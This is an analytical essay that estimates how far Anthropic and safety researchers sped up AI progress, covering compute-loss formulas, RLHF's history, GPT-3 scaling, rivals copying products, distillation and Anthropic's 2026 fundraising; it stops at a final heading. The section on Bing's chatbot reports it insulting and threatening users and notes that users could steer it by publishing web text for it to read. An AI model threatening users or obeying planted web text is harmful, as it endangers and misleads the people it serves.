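The formula compares two developers that need the same total amount of research to get through the period. The slower one does less research each month, so it needs more months to reach the total. The formula leaves out how much AI helps with research at each stage, because this affects both developers in the same way.

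Since research capacity doubles every 12 months, e^(γT) is the same as 2^(T/12). At full speed this is 2^(18/12), or about 2.83. If the developer halves its research from 50% to 25% of its compute, (x₀/x)^ε is the square root of 2, about 1.41. The right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59, which gives a period of 22.1 months. Halving research lengthens the period by only about four months, partly because the elasticity is low and partly because the developer reaches each later stage with more chips.

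Gan's main model gives each company its own separate research, but the same formula can describe a field that pools everything. For a different purpose, Gan considers such a field, in which every company immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. The following figures, which are illustrative and not Gan's results, treat the field as one developer and show the effect of one company leaving with its compute. A loss of one third represents one of three equal companies leaving, and a loss of 19% represents Anthropic leaving, based on its share of the five companies' compute at the end of 2025.

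| Research compute that leaves | How much rivals take up | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | None | 20.3 months | 2.3 months |
| One third | Half | 19.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 19% | None | 19.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 19% | Half | 18.6 months | 0.6 months |

These delays look like Karnofsky's "slight slowing down", and they don't depend much on the elasticity. If ε is 0.25, losing a third of research compute with no take-up delays the milestone by 1.5 months. If ε is 1, the delay is 3.1 months. When compute doubles every 6 months, losing a third of it sets a field's compute back about 3.5 months. As long as growth continues at the same rate, the loss can't delay the milestone by more than that, whatever the elasticity. Gan's growth rate is realistic for recent years, since OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

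The formula has no separate place for researchers, though. If the departing company takes people with rare skills out of the field, everyone else's chips might become less productive too, and the delay would be longer. The 18 months also come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the calibration as illustrative. The clock starts only when AI can already automate much of machine learning, so any months that Anthropic saved the field before that point don't count. (AI tools that speed up AI research could also change how long an early gain lasts.)

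Full pooling is another strong assumption. If companies shared nothing and didn't react to each other, Anthropic's departure would not change when OpenAI reached the milestone. It would delay the milestone only if Anthropic would have reached it first.

### When compute grows more slowly

The 3.5-month limit no longer holds if a company's departure slows the growth of compute instead of causing a one-time loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower compute growth could affect progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the longest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The paper argues that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

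The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. It finds longer delays for more demanding milestones. For example, the delay is longer for models that complete a task 80% of the time than for models that complete it half the time, because the more reliable models come later and more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

As a rough example, suppose frontier compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to threefold, which is about how fast the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025. Under the paper's rule, time horizons would grow about 21% more slowly. A milestone that had been 12 months away would take about 15 months, and one 36 months away would take about 45. Unlike the delay from a one-off loss, this delay keeps getting longer for as long as the slower growth lasts.

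This evidence is weaker than the neat rule suggests. The paper estimates the relationship using only OpenAI's data, because OpenAI has the best data on both compute and time horizons. OpenAI's staff grew along with its compute in those years, and it is hard to separate their effects using one company's history.

Anthropic's effect on overall AI progress depends on how much of the growth in compute would happen without it. Epoch AI notes that the two largest buyers can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. If they started with 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. If chips were that scarce, any that Anthropic gave up would be very valuable to OpenAI. Anthropic's departure would then probably slow frontier research less, unless its spending was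 also the reason manufacturers built the chips.

### How far ahead Anthropic is

If the companies don't help each other, Anthropic can directly bring a milestone forward by at most its lead over its nearest competitor. Suppose Anthropic reaches a milestone in month 20 and OpenAI reaches it in month 23. If OpenAI would have done exactly the same work without Anthropic, Anthropic brought the milestone forward by three months. If OpenAI would also have gained some of Anthropic's staff and chips, it might have finished in month 22, and the acceleration would be only two months.

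Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is probably the best recent case for a large lead. Anthropic compared its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos about 161 two months later. A gain of 8 points would have taken about six months at the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, so Mythos was roughly four months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from its human researchers, working without significant help from AI.

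Anthropic's lead over the trend may differ from its lead over OpenAI. If OpenAI's best model had matched Opus 4.6 in February and then improved at the old rate, OpenAI would have reached Mythos's score around August, four months after Anthropic. But OpenAI was developing its own new generation of models, which could have closed the gap sooner. Anthropic had also probably been using Mythos internally before announcing it, and OpenAI may have been doing the same with its own models, so we can't tell from the announcement dates who was ahead or by how much. Four months is a reasonable guess at the upper limit of Anthropic's direct effect on when that level of general capability arrived, and it was measured when Anthropic's lead was unusually large. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

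Anthropic's effect can exceed this limit if rivals learn from its work. In the example with months 20 and 23, suppose that OpenAI learned techniques from Anthropic that saved it six months. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have reached the milestone in month 29, so Anthropic's effect would be nine months, three times its lead. AI companies think that rivals learn from them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months so that competitors wouldn't benefit. Employees who change companies also take knowledge with them.

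Open-weight models show that the limit can be far too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. If a lead limited the effect, removing every company that builds closed models would delay AI by at most four months. Hardly anyone believes this, because the developers of open-weight models have learned so much from the companies they follow. OpenAI and Anthropic could also have learned a lot from each other, and we can't tell how much from the gap between their models.

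## Whether others would have found the same techniques

Rivals can learn from a developer's techniques even when its lead is small. Techniques from safety research spread especially easily, because safety researchers usually publish their work so that other developers will adopt it. If such a technique also makes models more useful, it helps every developer, including those with no interest in safety.

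Another developer might have found the same technique later, in which case the inventor should only be credited with the speed-up before then. Suppose a technique makes the whole field progress 5% faster, and another developer would have found it 12 months later. The inventor has put the field ahead by 5% of 12 months, or 0.6 months. That lead stops growing after the 12 months, because the field would have had the technique by then anyway. If the field already had a substitute that gave a 4% speed-up, the inventor added only about 1% over 12 months, which is less than four days.

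A technique accelerates progress by roughly (g − s) × d, where g is the speed-up from the technique, s is the speed-up from the best substitute, and d is the delay until somebody else would have found the technique. Most arguments about replaceability concern s or d.

### How a safety technique ended up in ChatGPT

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its initial training, a language model will continue any text, whether or not the continuation is helpful. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores two points higher than B, this probability is about 88%. The language model then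 produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) describes how he came to work on RLHF at OpenAI. He had written about the approach since 2015 because he thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people judging what a model does. Most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more persuasive. In their 2017 paper, they and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

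Applying the method to language took longer. An early attempt in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. OpenAI used it in early 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and in November for ChatGPT.

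People outside the safety community noticed the commercial value immediately. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post written shortly after InstructGPT was published, recommends the work even to readers who care only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion. This comparison makes g look large but doesn't determine s, because the larger model was ordinary GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

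### Would something else have worked as well?

The obvious substitute for RLHF is supervised training, in which people write or select good dialogues and the model learns to imitate them. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had built it this way. He attributes its success mostly to the free and convenient chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He also thinks that as RLHF became more commercially important, it became more certain that somebody would do it.

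He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. But they cover only his own contribution, and a world without RLHF would also lack the work that Irving, Amodei and everyone else did on it.

His main critic in the comments replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, except Anthropic, which didn't count because many of the same people worked there. DeepMind was another exception, as it used RLHF for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022. But DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper and had since hired Irving, so its example doesn't show that an independent team would have found the technique. As late as May 2023, Huyen (2023), a machine-learning engineer,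 described OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the only big users of RLHF, though she had seen many other attempts in progress.

The critic also pointed to the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when competitors could have built the same thing. The gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens this point. But the models improved a lot in that time, and a chatbot based on the original GPT-3 might not have been worth much.

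Nobody needed to reinvent a method that OpenAI and DeepMind had published, so the lack of an independent inventor is limited evidence that others wouldn't have found it without the paper. The basic idea was older. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, for example, had trained software agents on people's approval and disapproval in the late 2000s. After ChatGPT showed that the method could make a popular product, Meta took about eight months to release Llama 2, which it trained with more than a million human comparisons. Meta had the papers and a successful example to work from, so a company starting from the older research would probably have needed longer.

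Christiano and the critic also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano thinks Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided working on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Both could be right, because Christiano is considering progress without himself, while the critic is considering it without the safety community as a whole, which Schulman could not have replaced.

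If others would have developed RLHF later anyway, the length of that delay limits the benefits of developing it early as well as the harm. According to the critic, people used to defend RLHF research by saying that it probably wouldn't happen without them, while denying that it would speed up AI much. Christiano says he never doubted that somebody would do it eventually. He thinks doing it early was valuable because researchers could start sooner on the problems that RLHF doesn't solve. His position is consistent, but it means that the safety benefit also came from having RLHF earlier.

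Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough comparison for estimating s. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from RLHF. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how a chatbot handles people who are trying to make it misbehave. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about how it handles those people than about its average scores.

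Christiano grants that supervised training is worse. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that preference data is so rich that training on it is hard to replace. The reinforcement learning was easier to replace than the data. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

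### What Bing's chatbot showed

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and it was soon insulting and threatening some of its users. Christiano's critic saw it as a test of how a chatbot would behave without RLHF. If Microsoft had used the best available substitute and still got this behavior, the critic reasoned, then RLHF was what made a chatbot viable as a product.

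The claim that Bing's chatbot, code-named Sydney, lacked RLHF came from the writer Gwern Branwen. He guessed that Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model without the RLHF, hurriedly tuned it on sample dialogues, and released it to get ahead of Google. Simon Willison drew attention to this theory, which fitted some of his own suspicions, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*.

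Branwen was right that Bing ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed in March 2023. He later wrote that events had confirmed his whole theory, but the evidence about RLHF is more mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought the warnings were justified, noting that Microsoft soon limited how many responses a user could get in one session. The warnings are consistent with a model that lacked RLHF, but "more training" could mean other things.

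However, a New Yorker article from late 2023 says Microsoft did use RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. Branwen suspects that most of this happened after the trouble with Bing had started, and that the article blurred the order of events. An article republished by Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft might have put an existing RLHF model on top of a newer language model and found that it didn't work. Bing, the critic's example, would then be a failure of RLHF instead.

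Branwen's version still seems the most likely. But even if he is right, Bing is evidence about a rushed substitute rather than the best one. One participant in the discussion noted that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't have Bing's severe repetition, even though neither had RLHF. Bing also read web pages as it answered, so users could steer it by publishing text for it to find.

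The critic offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing with supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. The prediction was never properly tested, because Microsoft did use RLHF. Microsoft has since credited RLHF with "step-function improvements" in the quality of AI responses, which is decent evidence that it beat the alternatives available in 2023, at least for a company whose partner already knew how to use it.

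Without RLHF, the base models would still have existed. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI spent six months fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use. With a worse method, fine-tuning might have taken longer and delayed the public release, but OpenAI would have finished the initial training on the same date.

A reasonable guess is that RLHF for language models would have arrived one or two years later without the safety researchers, and that supervised training would have served much of the same purpose until then. If so, RLHF's earlier arrival had a small effect on the underlying technology, though it could have had a larger effect on chatbots as products and on the money that ChatGPT drew into AI.

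### The scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Christiano thinks safety researchers can be better criticized for helping to train large language models than for RLHF. The two kinds of work are connected. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to have meaningful conversations with it about human values, so that they could give it feedback. GPT-1 was too weak for this.

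According to Hao's book about OpenAI, Amodei's teams then trained larger and larger models, and for GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. At the time, people considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues doubted the plan would work, and others wanted to scale up more gradually.

One critic of Anthropic builds on this history to argue that the field would have moved much more slowly if safety researchers had refused to take part. The argument depends on other companies being unwilling to make the same bet, and Hao offers a good deal of evidence that they were:

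- Google invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models. But after GPT-3 its leaders still didn't accept a proposal from Jeff Dean to pool computing power for one giant model, until ChatGPT frightened them.
- Researchers at Meta asked for resources to build large language models, and when the leadership wasn't interested they had to scrape together their own.
- A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an expensive technology without a clear account of what it would be good for.

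The critic adds that OpenAI itself might have run short of computing power. Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft holding out against investing in OpenAI, and a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

One person who replied to the critic conceded that GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines", but thought it was better for large language models to come early, when chips were weaker. The same person said that Anthropic's leaders had advanced timelines significantly, but that an ordinary new employee's effect would be very small.

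Other developers were also scaling up language models before GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion that August, Google one with 11 billion in October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion. The size of the largest model had grown about elevenfold between February 2019 and February 2020. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around January 2021, only eight months after GPT-3.

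But eight months is probably too short. Even after GPT-3 had shown that such large models were possible, Huawei, DeepMind and Google took between 11 and 23 months to announce their own. Huawei announced a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, DeepMind one with 280 billion in December 2021, and Google one with 540 billion in April 2022. (Microsoft is a special case, because it could license GPT-3 instead of building its own.) GPT-2 had also encouraged the earlier models, so a world without any of OpenAI's scaling would have been further behind.

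This suggests that Amodei and his colleagues brought models of GPT-3's size forward by a year or two, and perhaps more. The critic's guess of at least a few years for a product like ChatGPT is higher but not absurd, since a company also has to decide to turn its model into a product. On this evidence, scaling was harder to replace than RLHF, because somebody had to be willing to spend a lot of money before anyone knew whether it would work.

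### Simultaneous discovery in science

The history of science gives some reason to expect that others would have found most of these techniques. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such cases are the rule, and that many apparent exceptions arose because other people stopped working on a problem once somebody had published first.

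However, a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common single ones are, and "simultaneous" covers a wide range of delays. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone on the same day. Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz. Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace wrote to him with the same idea. All three cases support the claim that someone else would have made the discovery, but the delay d ranges from a day or less to about two decades.

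Scaling laws are a multiple discovery too. In 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper, researchers at Baidu reported that the errors of several kinds of AI model fall predictably as the training data grows. The two findings weren't entirely independent, since Amodei had worked at Baidu earlier. Although Baidu published first, OpenAI was the one that built GPT-3. The usual examples of multiple discovery in the history of science are mostly ideas that one person could work out or test cheaply, so they are a poor guide to how long others would have taken to risk millions of dollars on a single training run.

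### How fast rivals match each other now

By 2024, many companies had the money and chips to copy a promising technique, and they did so within months. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code on a programmer's computer, on 24 February 2025.

| Product | Rival product | Time between releases |
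|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | OpenAI's Codex CLI | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Google's Gemini CLI | 17 weeks |

These rivals varied in quality, so the table shows how long a company took to release something of the same kind rather than something better.

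These times are probably shorter than d, because rivals had seen the original product, or at least knew that it worked, which should have made them faster. Without o1, DeepSeek would probably have needed more than another ten weeks. Still, ten weeks is so short that DeepSeek had almost certainly started before o1 came out. This counts against the view that other companies took the idea seriously only after OpenAI had demonstrated it, though rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning had been in the press since late 2023.

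Anthropic was not the first to release a coding agent. The startup Cognition announced Devin, which it called an AI software engineer, in March 2024, and researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent soon afterwards. Anthropic contributed an agent that worked well enough for many programmers to rely on, and how well it worked depended on the underlying Claude model as much as on the idea. OpenAI released a product of the same form seven weeks after Anthropic did, which suggests that Anthropic brought coding agents forward by months at most.

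Companies have tried to make copying harder by publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune that limiting information about how companies build such models would become important for safety. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users. Rivals still released reasoning models within months, but we don't know how much sooner they would have done so with full access to this information.

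### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also copy a model without knowing how its developer built it. In distillation, the company sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the answers.

An experiment DeepSeek published in January 2025 gives an idea of how much a small model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it in two separate ways. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition to 47%. Training it instead on roughly 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, raised the score to 72.6% and cost less.

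In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

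Anthropic also argued that the rapid progress of these companies depends significantly on what they extract from American models. It was defending American restrictions on chip exports, which some people thought had failed because Chinese models were improving so fast. But if the claim is true, Anthropic is speeding up some of its least cautious rivals against its wishes, which is evidence that its effect on the field is more than slight.

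How awkward it is depends on what the students would do without Claude. They could learn from another model instead, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models too. Claude's marginal effect is then the difference between learning from Claude and learning from the next-best model whose answers they can get. This difference is probably largest in coding and agentic tasks, where Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated their efforts.

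Distillation also helps followers more than leading developers, because a student model that only imitates its teacher will rarely surpass it. It could easily bring forward by several months the date when ten companies have a dangerous capability, while hardly changing when the first company gets it.

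## Effects on investment

ChatGPT's success drew money into AI, even if its training method was easy to replace. That money can speed up companies that copied nothing from ChatGPT, because it pays for their chips and researchers. In 2023 Christiano and the critic of his work on RLHF tried to estimate how many weeks of AI progress ChatGPT had added by attracting investment. Their method also works, roughly, for the much larger sums that Anthropic raised and spent in 2026.

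### From a successful product to an earlier milestone

Four things have to happen before a successful product brings a milestone forward, and each depends on an assumption:

- The product raises investors' expectations. This assumes that they wouldn't soon have learned the same thing from another product.
- Higher expectations bring more money into AI. This assumes that the money comes from outside AI and not from the developer's rivals.
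- The money buys more computing power. This assumes that manufacturers can make more chips, and don't just charge more for the same ones.
- The computing power brings the milestone forward. This assumes that companies use it for research that leads there, and not only to serve customers.

Suppose a company raises $10 billion after a product launch. If half of that money would have gone to rivals anyway, half of the rest only pushes up chip prices, and half of the extra chips serve customers, the launch has added $1.25 billion of computing power for research. But the effect can also be larger than $10 billion, because the company's success may persuade investors to back its rivals too.

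### How many weeks ChatGPT was worth

The critic, whom Christiano calls Oliver in a footnote, first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, on top of GPT-3's effect. Oliver attributed this to ChatGPT setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned how broadly the critic defined investment. The critic guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that total, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of this size.

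Another participant thought the total was far too high, and guessed that the big companies could use only about $50 billion in 2023. A lower total makes ChatGPT's relative effect larger. If the critic was right about the new companies and this participant was right about the big ones, $10 billion would be nearly 7% of the total.

Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2% to 5% would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, and that an increase in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. He didn't show a calculation, but a simple check gives a similar answer. If computing power grows fourfold a year, having 2% more puts the field about 5 days ahead of schedule, and having 5% more puts it about 13 days ahead. If computing power instead grows 60% a year, the same percentages put the field two to five weeks ahead.

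Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT accelerated AI progress by one to four weeks in total. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, although the two now agreed about the $10 billion.

| Input | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar, compared with an average dollar of AI investment | The same | 3 to 5 times as large |
| Later investment | Less than a week if the increase lasts one year, 1 to 2 weeks if it lasts | The increase probably raises total investment further |
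| Chance of a much larger race | No separate allowance | A small chance of a very large effect |
| Acceleration from the release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

The second row accounts for about half of the critic's figure. Multiplying one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, with a middle value of about 6. The middle of the critic's range is 12 weeks, so the other 6 must come from further investment and the chance of a much larger race. A 6% chance that ChatGPT brought general AI forward by two years would add about 6 weeks, but a 1% chance would add only one. It is hard to see how anyone could have told a 1% chance from a 6% chance in early 2023.

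The multiplier of three to five is also uncertain. It came from the critic's older guess, which the critic called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up general AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed directly at it. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment goes to such research, an average dollar counts for 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of a research dollar. For the investment ChatGPT prompted to count three times as much per dollar, about half of it would have to go to research aimed at general AI, and for five times as much, nearly 95% would. The critic thought most of the money went to projects inside Google and to the AI industry in general, so three looks more plausible than five.

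In February 2023 UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any consumer application before it. The critic then raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. The same increase would raise the range of 8 to 16 weeks to 12 to 24 weeks.

### Whether such claims add up to too much

Christiano also doubted the $10 billion figure because people could make similar claims about too many other things. His examples included the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and the release of GPT-3. If each of these had such a large effect, he argued, together they would explain far more than all of the variation in AI investment.

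He later corrected this argument. The standard deviation of a quantity measures how far it typically falls from its average, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their standard deviations don't. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by about $10 billion, the variance of the total is 100 × 10², or 10,000, so its standard deviation is only $100 billion. The sizes of the separate effects add up to $1,000 billion, but the effects mostly cancel out because some push investment up and others push it down.

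This correction makes the critic's claim easier to believe. The critic had assumed that AI investment varies by about 50% depending on the year, and that successful products account for half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT would be 8% to 20% of that. But if the 50% is a standard deviation and products account for half of the variance, the same effect would account for only about 0.3% to 2% of the variance due to products.

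The correction works only for independent causes, but the items on Christiano's list depend heavily on each other. ChatGPT needed both transformers and OpenAI to exist, so crediting $10 billion to each of them counts some of the same money several times.

It also doesn't account for Christiano's point about replaceability. He thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed how good language models were no later than the release of GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would otherwise have caused the same rise, ChatGPT added about $3 billion in total. Christiano therefore preferred to ask how much investment a product brings forward, and by how long.

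The critic guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment more than ChatGPT did. If so, Anthropic's founders may have affected investment more while they were at OpenAI than OpenAI did by releasing ChatGPT after they left.

### What Anthropic has raised, earned and promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Investment followed revenue closely. Augment Pulse puts annualised revenue at $14 billion when Anthropic announced a funding round in February and at $47 billion when it announced the next one in May. The May round raised $65 billion, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) includes in Anthropic's $122 billion of cash and short-term investments.

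Anthropic's public offering in November was larger still. The offering and a private sale of shares to some of the company's suppliers together raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

One contract lets Google make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to documents filed with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Expected revenue also limits how much computing power Anthropic is willing to order. Amodei said in February 2026 that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and got only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (quoted in Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*).

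However, investors' money has paid for little of Anthropic's computing power so far. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion by its October filing and still had $131 billion of it. Revenue from customers was covering its costs. In the second quarter, Tully reports, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. With the proceeds of the offering, it now has roughly $250 billion to spend, so most of the effect of these funding rounds on AI progress is probably still to come.

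Anthropic has already promised to spend more than that. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the total reported for the end of October is $900.9 billion. These totals presumably differ because they include different contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that at least $121.3 billion will go to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

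These totals look less overwhelming as yearly amounts. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, so its minimum is about $11 billion a year. Anthropic also pays only as the capacity becomes available. Its contract for xAI's Colossus data centres runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital.

### New money and diverted money

The money that Anthropic adds to frontier AI can be written as:

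N = M × (1 − d) + R

- N is the net increase in spending on frontier AI.
- M is what Anthropic spends.
- d is the share of M that rivals would have raised or earned without Anthropic.
- R is any extra spending by everyone else because of Anthropic's success. It is negative if Anthropic discourages investment in other companies.

Nobody can observe d or R directly, but the different sources of Anthropic's money give some idea of d.

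**Private investors.** Anthropic's rounds don't seem to have drawn on a fixed supply of money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), and Anthropic still raised $65 billion two months later. OpenAI might have raised even more without a competitor, though. By December it had reduced the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion, less than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's valuation was also below the $2 trillion people had expected earlier, so investors' doubts about AI may simply have lowered both.

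**Stock-market investors.** The public offering probably brought in more new money than the private rounds. Oreskovic describes Anthropic as the first company to go public whose only business is making frontier models. Before the offering, a fund that wanted to bet on AI could buy Nvidia shares, but usually from another investor, so Nvidia received nothing. A fund that buys newly issued Anthropic shares gives its money to a frontier developer. That money isn't new if the fund would otherwise have bought new shares in OpenAI or in SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its own offering in June.

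**Suppliers.** Seven companies that sell to Anthropic bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the offering, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Google's purchase of about $10 billion was hardly any new money, because it cut the further funding Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of shares, also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it.

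Critics call such deals circular, because suppliers invest money that comes back to them as sales. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals* cites an estimate that Nvidia has backed nearly a third of the AI companies founded since 2023 that have reached a valuation of $1 billion. Circular deals can still speed up AI progress, because a supplier that accepts shares instead of cash still delivers chips, and Anthropic gets them before it has earned the money for them from customers. But counting the same money as both an investment and a sale would be a mistake.

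Most of Anthropic's spending can't be circular, because suppliers provided only 22% of the $119.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least six times that amount.

**Customers.** A company that pays for Claude might otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, so some of Anthropic's revenue is diverted from rivals too. MacroMicro notes that Anthropic's rise coincided with new doubts about OpenAI's revenue, which fits this explanation, but it concludes that competition is expanding the whole market because the large cloud companies kept raising their spending. Anthropic's revenue was more than $30 billion higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Rivals probably wouldn't have earned all of that without Claude, particularly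 the part from programmers who started paying for coding agents because Claude's worked well.

New money doesn't immediately become new chips. Anthropic doubled how much its customers could use Claude when it rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*. Those chips already existed, so the deal moved computing power from one developer to another without adding any. It may have added some later by helping to finance a direct competitor. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could spend Anthropic's payments on more data centres, and it disclosed the contract to investors shortly before its own public offering.

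### Whether one company's revenue raised everyone's spending

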